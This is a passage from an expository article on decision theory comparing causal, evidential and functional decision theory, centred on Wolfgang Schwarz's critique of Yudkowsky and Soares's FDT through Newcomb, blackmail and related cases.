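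A commenter replied with a version in which CDT seems to do badly instead. A smoke-lover now gets 10 from smoking if the hunter is going to destroy it, −90 from smoking if not, and 0 from abstaining. If it is 50% confident that it is a smoke-lover, smoking has a causal expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40. So it abstains, even though the hunter will in fact destroy it and smoking would have brought it 10. Another commenter defended this choice as the right one for a robot that knows so little about itself.

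The first commenter blamed the calculation, which combines a smoke-lover's utilities with the credences of a robot that doesn't know it is a smoke-lover. Smoking Lesion 2 has the same feature, because you weigh the outcomes by your mild preference for smoking while leaving open whether your desire to smoke is overwhelming. Someone who thinks an agent's credences about its desires should match its utilities can reject the case, so it is not a decisive objection to EDT.

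In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz agreed with Ahmed and Huw Price that medical Newcomb problems would have to be highly unusual. But in the 2021 post he argues that EDT is in trouble if it gives clearly bad advice in any case we can coherently imagine, even an unrealistic one.

### A partner who thinks like you

Ahmed accepts only versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma as realistic Newcomb problems. In the textbook's version, you and your partner must each decide whether to confess. You care only about your own prison sentence, and each year of it has a utility of −1.

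| | She confesses | She stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| You confess | −5 | 0 |
| You stay silent | −8 | −1 |

Your partner is like you in certain respects, and you are 80% confident that she will choose whatever you choose. Under EDT:

- Confessing: −5 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = −4
- Remaining silent: −8 × 0.2 + (−1) × 0.8 = −2.4

EDT favours silence here, and would for any confidence above two-thirds that your partner will choose as you do. CDT favours confessing, which saves you three years if your partner confesses and one year if she doesn't. Your silence would be evidence that she will stay silent too, but it wouldn't cause her to.

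You may not be able to notice a shared way of thinking before you decide, as you can a craving, so the simple tickle defence helps less here. But the case is less useful to supporters of CDT than the smoking case, because *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* concedes that neither answer is obviously wrong.

An exercise in the textbook applies the same reasoning to voting. You value a win for candidate A at 100, a win for candidate B at −100, and the act of voting at −1. You are about 99.99% sure that a single vote won't decide the election. The causal benefit of voting is then at most 0.0001 × 200 = 0.02, so CDT favours staying at home. But you expect 1–2% of A's supporters to make the same decision as you, for the same reasons. EDT favours voting if it would raise your credence in a win for A by more than 0.005, which it probably would in a close election.

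Schwarz thinks that even Newcomb's original problem could be made fairly realistic without a demon. Someone gives you a pill that briefly stops you forming memories, then offers you a transparent box with $10 in it and an opaque box. The money will go to your favourite charity. They tell you that you faced the same choice yesterday, also after taking the pill. They say they put $1,000 in the opaque box today only if you took just that box yesterday. This needn't be true, as long as you believe it. If you had watched them predict other people's choices in this way, Schwarz thinks your credence in the story might well be above 0.8.

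### When favouring an option makes it look worse

CDT also has difficulties, because what it favours can depend on what you expect to do. The textbook's main example is Death in Damascus. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there, as Death had planned.

Suppose you are the man. Death is a very good predictor and has already decided where to wait for you. If you lean towards Aleppo, you should expect to find Death there, so Damascus looks better. If you lean towards Damascus, Aleppo looks better for the same reason. Neither choice seems rational under CDT, and the textbook leaves open how both could be wrong.

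In his blog post *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, Schwarz says he thinks CDT recommends being undecided in such cases, with all the options looking equally good. Another example from the textbook shows how this could work. You may take one of three boxes, and a demon has predicted which one you will take.

| | Predicted red | Predicted green | Predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
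| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

If you lean strongly towards red or green, the other looks better than the one you favour. The two look equally good when you are two-thirds inclined to take red and one-third inclined to take green. Each then has an expected value of £110, more than the transparent box offers. Reasoning can't take you any further, so Schwarz suggests that some process outside your conscious reasoning makes the final choice.

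This answer is less comfortable in Ahmed's version of Death in Damascus. For a small fee, you can toss a coin that Death can't predict to decide where you go. Tossing it would reduce your chance of dying from nearly 1 to 1/2. But if you are undecided, CDT seems to give you a 1/2 chance of dying in either city without the fee.

In *Dicing with death*, a 2017 post, Schwarz replies that it matters whether Death can also predict how your indecision will end. Let survival be worth 10, death 0 and the fee d. The average results then appear to be:

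| What Death can predict | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the end of indecision | 5 | 5 − d |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the end of indecision | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

EDT does better only in the third row. Schwarz argues that CDT doesn't recommend indecision there, because staying undecided means certain death and any definite choice looks better. But no definite choice is stable either. Each city looks worse once you have settled on it, and if you are sure you will toss the coin, going straight to Aleppo offers the same chance of survival for free.

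Schwarz admits that it is "a little awkward" for CDT to allow no choice and no state of indecision. He suggests that decision theory may offer no guidance here, or may need a further rule, such as one that favours tossing the coin. In a later post, *Decision problems without equilibria*, he was still unsure what to say about cases like this.

In the three pilots problem, CDT allows too many stable states instead of none. The problem grew out of a comment on Schwarz's blog by a reader called D, about aircraft with three autopilots that decide by majority vote. In *The three pilots problem for CDT*, Schwarz moves it to a spaceship bound for Betelgeuse, which diverts to a service station only if at least two of its three pilots vote to divert. There is a small chance that cosmic rays have hit a pilot, who will then vote at random and need treatment. It is best to divert if a pilot has been hit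 and to continue otherwise. You are one of the pilots and know that you haven't been hit.

Your vote matters only if the other two disagree. They have the same information and goals, so it seems they would disagree only if the rays had hit one of them, in which case the ship should divert. CDT therefore seems to favour voting to divert. If all the pilots reason this way, the ship will always divert, almost always unnecessarily. Under EDT, voting to continue is evidence that the others will do the same, and the ship reaches Betelgeuse. Schwarz says the case feels like a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though all the pilots want the same thing.

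The argument for diverting has a loophole, since healthy pilots might also disagree if CDT allows them to vote either way. Suppose that each of the others has a 1% chance of having been hit, and that healthy pilots vote to divert with small probability p. The chance that the others disagree because of a hit is about 0.01, and your vote to divert is then worth 1. The chance that they disagree although both are healthy is about 2p, and your vote to continue is then worth 10. The two expected gains are equal when p is 0.0005, so in one stable state healthy pilots vote to continue with probability 0.9995. In another, they all vote to divert.

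If CDT allows any stable state, Schwarz thinks you should still vote to divert, because you can't expect healthy pilots to disagree often enough. He would prefer a rule requiring rational agents to choose the best stable state, which would get the ship to Betelgeuse almost every time. But this rule adds to the textbook's causal formula, and EDT reaches the same result without it.

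## Schwarz's critique of functional decision theory

EDT favours one-boxing and, unless the tickle defence works, not smoking. CDT favours two-boxing and smoking. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue that each theory gets one of these cases wrong and that a better theory, which they call functional decision theory (FDT), would favour one-boxing and smoking. They wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, outside academic philosophy.

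Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal. He recommended accepting a resubmission with major revisions, but the paper had already gone through one round of revisions, and the editors rejected it. He doesn't normally publish his referee reports, but he posted this one on his blog in 2018 because the authors are well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why philosophers have been slow to take up FDT. He also thinks the theory is wrong, but he treats that as a separate matter, since published papers rarely convince him either. Two years later, the *Journal of Philosophy* published a paper on FDT by Levinstein and Soares, *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

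### How FDT evaluates an act

Yudkowsky and Soares treat an agent's way of deciding as a mathematical function that takes beliefs and goals as input and outputs an act. A CDT agent asks what would happen if she performed an act, whereas an FDT agent asks what would happen if her decision function were to output that act. The difference matters when the same function is also computed elsewhere, for example in the mind of someone predicting her.

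Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and one shows 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, the other will too, although neither affects the other. They say that both displays "subjunctively depend" on the same function. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is a mere correlation, because if one had been green, the other would still have been pink.

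In the textbook's notation, FDT has a formula much like CDT's:

U(O₁)·Cr(O₁//F outputs A) + … + U(Oₙ)·Cr(Oₙ//F outputs A)

Here F is the agent's decision function and O₁ to Oₙ are the possible outcomes. The double stroke again stands for subjunctive supposition, but the agent now supposes something about F instead of supposing that she performs A.

Take Newcomb's Problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. If F had a different output, she would very probably have made a different prediction. So under FDT:

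- One-boxing: 1,000,000 × 0.99 + 0 × 0.01 = 990,000
- Two-boxing: 1,001,000 × 0.01 + 1,000 × 0.99 = 11,000

EDT gives the same figures, but the two theories differ on whether to smoke. Whatever causes the cancer does not compute F's output, so an FDT agent's credence in cancer is the same on either supposition about that output, and she smokes.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend treating Newcomb's Problem and the smoking case differently with an argument about commitments. Suppose a CDT agent could bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor makes her prediction, or bind herself not to smoke before the cancer spreads. She would make the first commitment, because it would make her much more likely to get the million, and refuse the second, because it would do nothing for her health. So the cases differ in a way that matters even to a causal decision theorist.

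### Three cases against FDT

Schwarz tests FDT on three cases.

| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin | Confess | Stay silent | Stay silent |
| Newcomb's Problem with transparent boxes | Take both | Take both | Take one |
| Blackmail for $1 | Pay | Pay | Refuse |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police have arrested Twinky and her clone, each of whom cares only about her own sentence. Each gets five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. As with the like-minded partner in the textbook, CDT favours confessing and EDT favours silence. FDT also favours silence, because the same function produces both decisions. Schwarz originally called FDT's advice "insane" in all three cases. He later withdrew the word for this case, though he still thinks that Twinky should confess.

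EDT recommends taking one box in the original problem but both when the boxes are transparent. You can see $1,000 in the left box and, say, $1,000,000 in the right one, which the demon filled because she predicted that you would take only that box. Taking both gets you $1,001,000, and taking only the right one gets you $1,000,000. Your choice gives you no evidence about the million, since you can already see it. Someone who one-boxes in the original problem on evidential grounds can therefore agree with Schwarz that FDT is wrong here.

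An FDT agent asks what would happen if F's output *on seeing a full box* were different. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the demon fills the box if she predicts that you would take only that box on seeing it full. Suppose she is 99% accurate and that you would take both boxes if you saw an empty one. Then:

- Taking one: 1,000,000 × 0.99 + 1,000 × 0.01 = 990,010
- Taking both: 1,001,000 × 0.01 + 1,000 × 0.99 = 11,000

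So the FDT agent leaves $1,000 behind even though she can see the million. When she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines a situation in which the right-hand box is probably empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend this with Parfit's Hitchhiker. You are dying in the desert, and a driver will take you to town only if she predicts that you will pay her $1,000 once you are there. At that point, CDT and EDT both favour keeping the money, so the driver leaves anyone who follows either theory to die. The problem has the same structure as the one with transparent boxes, yet some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that we shouldn't put much faith in such intuitions. This weakens Schwarz's appeal to intuition, although, as they acknowledge, people may also feel a moral duty to pay someone who saved their life.

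In the Blackmail case, you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible. You are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone. FDT favours refusing, because if your decision procedure recommended that, she would probably never have threatened you. Schwarz replies that she has already threatened you, and that you can no longer choose not to be in this situation.

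Some supporters of FDT answer that the choice happens more than once. Heighn argues in *The omnizoid Heighn FDT debate 3* that your decision procedure also makes the choice in the predictor's head. A reader of Schwarz's blog quoted a similar argument, that "you" might be only a hypothetical person the blackmailer is considering. Schwarz is sure that he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

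In 2022 a commenter whom Schwarz addresses as James objected that FDT's advice depends on the blackmailer's error rate. Yudkowsky and Soares work through a case in which exposure would cost $1,000,000 and the blackmailer wants $1,000. People who pay lose $1,000, while those who refuse lose $1,000,000 whenever the blackmailer mistakes them for someone who would pay. If she makes this mistake 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, and FDT favours refusing. At 0.11%, which their paper misprints as 0.011%, refusing costs $1,100 on average, and FDT favours paying.

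If the blackmailer wants only $1, the break-even error rate is one in a million. Schwarz accepts that the error rate matters, but replies that a blackmailer could still be reliable enough for FDT to favour ruin over losing $1. The arithmetic supports both points, since the case needs a far better predictor than any real blackmailer but remains possible.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post on the Alignment Forum, raises a different objection, that when one outcome is so much worse than the other, fear tempts us to play safe, which obscures the intuition the example should isolate. But a commenter called D, whose remarks also led to the three pilots problem, had already produced a case with small sums. In Schwarz's reconstruction, Alice gives Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She convinces him that on Monday she worked out what FDT would recommend on Friday,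 and would have given him only $10 if it had recommended keeping the money. Under FDT, Fred compares ending up with $11 to ending up with $10, so he hands over the $9. Handing it over still seems wrong, although he has little to fear.

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) uses an example with higher stakes. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it, and the right one is empty but costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times has left a note explaining that she put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right-hand box. FDT favours the left-hand box, unless avoiding that death is worth more than 10²⁶ dollars to you. MacAskill objects that if you know exactly what each act will lead to, you should choose the act with the best result.

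### Do FDT agents do better?

Schwarz admits that he can't prove his verdicts from neutral premises. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that FDT agents get more utility, and Schwarz replies that this depends on how we measure success.

One way to measure how well a decision theory does is to compare people in the same situation. Among people who have received the blackmailer's threat, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. Whether people see a million or nothing in the right-hand box, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more than those who take only that one. CDT agents do better on this measure, which Schwarz also uses against the argument that one-boxers end up richer.

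The other way is to also count how an agent's dispositions affect which situations she gets into. Blackmailers usually leave FDT agents alone, and demons usually give them full boxes. Schwarz thinks it makes sense to count these effects. We would then be asking which decision rule an engineer should give an agent to maximize her lifetime utility. Even then, FDT might not win, since someone could set out to punish people for following it.

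In 2019 a commenter argued that Schwarz's unlucky FDT agents are impossible if the predictors are perfect and rare if they aren't, so FDT does better either way. Schwarz replied that he had imperfect predictors in mind. He agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average, but he prefers to test theories across many decision problems, no matter how people came to face them. He admitted that he couldn't prove his test was better. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* describes the dispute as one in which critics judge the branch and defenders judge the policy.

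Schwarz uses a case called Procreation to argue that FDT agents can have worse lives even when nobody is punishing them. In this case, you know that having children would make you miserable, and you have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, you might well not exist, and you would rather be miserable than not exist.

Suppose, for illustration, that a life without children is worth 10 to you, a life with children 6, and never existing 0, and that you are 50% confident in the story about your father. Under FDT, not having children is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is less than 6, so FDT says you should have them. CDT and EDT agents know that they exist, so they compare 10 with 6 and remain childless.

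James objected that the story is impossible. Your father's existence did not depend on his choice in the way yours does, so he would have decided against having children. Schwarz answered that you need only have reason to *believe* that he faced the same choice. This seems enough to make the story consistent, since your father could have believed the same about his own father, and so on back to an ancestor whose belief was false.

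Another commenter called the comparison unfair, because not having children leads to a good life for a CDT agent and to no life for an FDT agent. In Schwarz's story, both agents have a father who followed FDT. If each agent's father had followed the agent's own theory, many of the CDT agents would never have been born. Which comparison is fair depends on what counts as the same choice, as in Newcomb's Problem.

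Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does best in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand. Schwarz replies that a two-boxer won't accept Newcomb's Problem as fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. An evidentialist can understand "depends" in a way that often makes EDT the winner. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no formal definition of fairness. They give the example of a game that punishes anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of a certain FDT agent. The punishment depends only on what people do, but that agent always loses.

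### Binding yourself and choosing now

Schwarz returned to FDT in a 2022 blog post, *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, after teaching the problem to undergraduates. Few of the one-boxers in the class were evidentialists. Many agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both are transparent. They argued that committing to one-boxing makes it likely that the demon will put in the million.

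Schwarz agrees that you should bind yourself to one-boxing if you can do so before the demon makes her prediction. But binding, as he uses the word, turns your future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making a decision. So a rational agent might end up taking one box, but could not rationally decide to. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if it is rational to commit yourself, it is also rational to act predictably as if you had. They also object that, by CDT's own standard, its followers should stop using it in future problems of this kind.

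Usually you won't know about the problem in advance, so you would have to bind yourself just in case. Schwarz argues that this might not pay, because you might instead face what he calls Newcomb's Revenge. This time the demon has tried to detect what you would do in the *original* problem. She has put a million in the opaque box if you would take both boxes there, and left it empty if you would take one. The transparent box again contains $1,000, and everyone should now take both. If the demons are always right, people get:

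| | Newcomb's Problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Would one-box in the original | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Would two-box in the original | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Someone who faces each problem once gets $1,001,000 in total as a one-boxer and $1,002,000 as a two-boxer. Schwarz finds the two problems equally far-fetched, so he thinks we can't say which disposition would pay better without knowing more about the world.

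Yudkowsky and Soares had already set such cases aside as unfair, because the reward depends on what you would do in a different problem. Schwarz sees no relevant difference, since both demons reward a disposition. Only the demon in the original problem predicts the very choice you are making. But this difference doesn't help someone who is deciding which disposition to have for life, because they need to know how often they will meet each demon.

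A reader argued in 2023 that vengeful demons are rare and that we meet the original demon far more often, because people judge each other's characters all the time and reward those they can trust. Schwarz replied that problems like Newcomb's may be common if people care only about things like money or years in prison, but that real people also care about others and about their own integrity and reputation.

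In 2018 Schwarz had already proposed an alternative to FDT along these lines. If he were designing a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others. Suppose Twinky minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own:

| | Clone confesses | Clone stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Twinky confesses | −10 | −10 |
| Twinky stays silent | −10 | −2 |

Silence is now never worse than confessing and sometimes better, so CDT favours it as long as her clone might stay silent. Similarly, someone too proud to give in to blackmail will refuse to pay, and blackmailers who know this will leave them alone. Schwarz's agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's Problem, but Schwarz thinks people practically never face it.

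James objected that this blurs the distinction between goals and strategies, and proposed testing decision theories as programmers test code. Each theory would be a program that takes a decision problem and returns a strategy, and each problem would be a program that scores the strategy. A theory passes if its strategy gets the highest possible score. According to James, FDT passes every test and other theories don't. Schwarz replied that FDT is still only a sketch, and that someone has to decide what counts as passing. In Blackmail, refusing to pay scores higher if the test starts before the blackmailer's prediction, but paying scores higher if it starts after the threat.

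### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

Schwarz calls FDT a sketch mainly because its formula involves supposing that a function F has a certain output. A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If F's output is one-boxing, then supposing that it is two-boxing is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 = 3159. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and say that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that it has no satisfactory account of such suppositions. Their formula works if someone supplies a graph of everything that depends on F's output, but they don't know how to construct the graph in general. Levinstein and Soares add that FDT needs an account of when two algorithms are similar.

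The textbook's account of subjunctive supposition doesn't help here, because it is about events that happen at a certain time. F's output is not such an event, and it is the same in every possible world.

Mathematicians suppose falsehoods when they prove something by deriving a contradiction from its denial. But they then accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Schwarz points out that an FDT agent who reasoned this way would conclude that if F's output were two-boxing, the box would be empty, would contain a million, and would contain a round square.

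Suppose instead that she remains certain of basic arithmetic. Some of what she is certain of then entails that what she is supposing is false, so her credences no longer obey the laws of probability. It is also unclear whether F's outputs in other problems would stay the same if its output in this problem were different. If they would not, FDT might recommend an act because a different act would be useful in a different problem.

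Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians can reason about conjectures that may be false. But FDT needs more than that, because an agent may be almost certain what F's output is and still have to suppose that it is something else.

Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses A, since this supposition is possible even if it is false. Yudkowsky and Soares reject a similar idea. They argue that the predictor studied the function the agent actually has, so to change the prediction, the agent must still suppose that *this* function behaved differently.

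Alexander Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, agrees with Schwarz on this point. FDT requires an impossible supposition only if "your decision function" has to mean the function you actually have. If it can mean whichever function you would have in the imagined situation, the supposition is possible, and FDT still favours one-boxing and smoking. Kocurek, who supports CDT, thinks the second reading suits most people, because they don't know which function they use. The first may suit artificial agents that can inspect their own code.

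The easier reading may not cover every case Yudkowsky and Soares want, since they think FDT also applies to distant strangers who happen to compute the same function. Those strangers might have been just as they are even if you had been a different kind of agent.

Kocurek also answers the worry about probability. When an agent supposes something impossible, we can treat her as giving new meanings to words such as "not" and "and", while we keep their ordinary meanings when we state the laws of probability. Her credences can then obey those laws. Kocurek leaves open how to decide which new meanings are reasonable in a given case.

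### Recent attempts to make FDT precise

*Operationalizing FDT*, another Alignment Forum post, keeps the impossible supposition and tries to define it. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, you know that you are in town, but whether you got there depends on F's output. To favour paying, an agent must "forget" facts like this before working out what would happen if F's output were different. The post suggests using patterns of probability from before the agent knew the mathematical facts to decide which of them depend on which, but one step still relies on intuition.

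*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* concedes that the critics are right about the original formulation and drops the impossible supposition. The agent starts with the act that CDT favours. She then looks for something in the world that probably matches her own decision process, such as a simulation of her. If she can do better by relying on the match, allowing for the chance that the match isn't real, she does so. Otherwise she follows CDT. This partly answers Schwarz's formal complaint, but not his complaint about the verdicts. The post still defends refusing the blackmailer and taking the box with the bomb, accepting the losses in these cases because they result from a policy that usually does better.

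Any version of FDT also needs an account of which predictors count. MacAskill points out that a predictor doesn't have to model your reasoning. If Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, she can predict your choice just from where you are from. That prediction doesn't depend on F, so FDT seems to favour two-boxing. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts this result. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), which defends CDT's advice in a range of realistic cases, concludes that FDT loses a major argument if predictors rely on such categories.

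Other researchers have built formal models of such problems without relying on FDT. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) adds a variable for the agent's decision theory to an ordinary causal model. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a theory of agents that are part of the world they predict, mentions FDT as an option but uses conditional probabilities, as EDT does. One reason is that current machine-learning models estimate these probabilities and do not easily allow causal interventions.

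In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), an agent chooses the probability p with which it will one-box. A predictor with accuracy α reads this policy and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). If α is 0.5, the prediction does not depend on the policy, and if α is 1, this probability equals p. The agent one-boxes when the predictor is accurate enough, and it never has to suppose a mathematical falsehood. But this works because the model already specifies how the prediction depends on the policy, whereas an FDT agent would have to work out for herself what depends on her decision.
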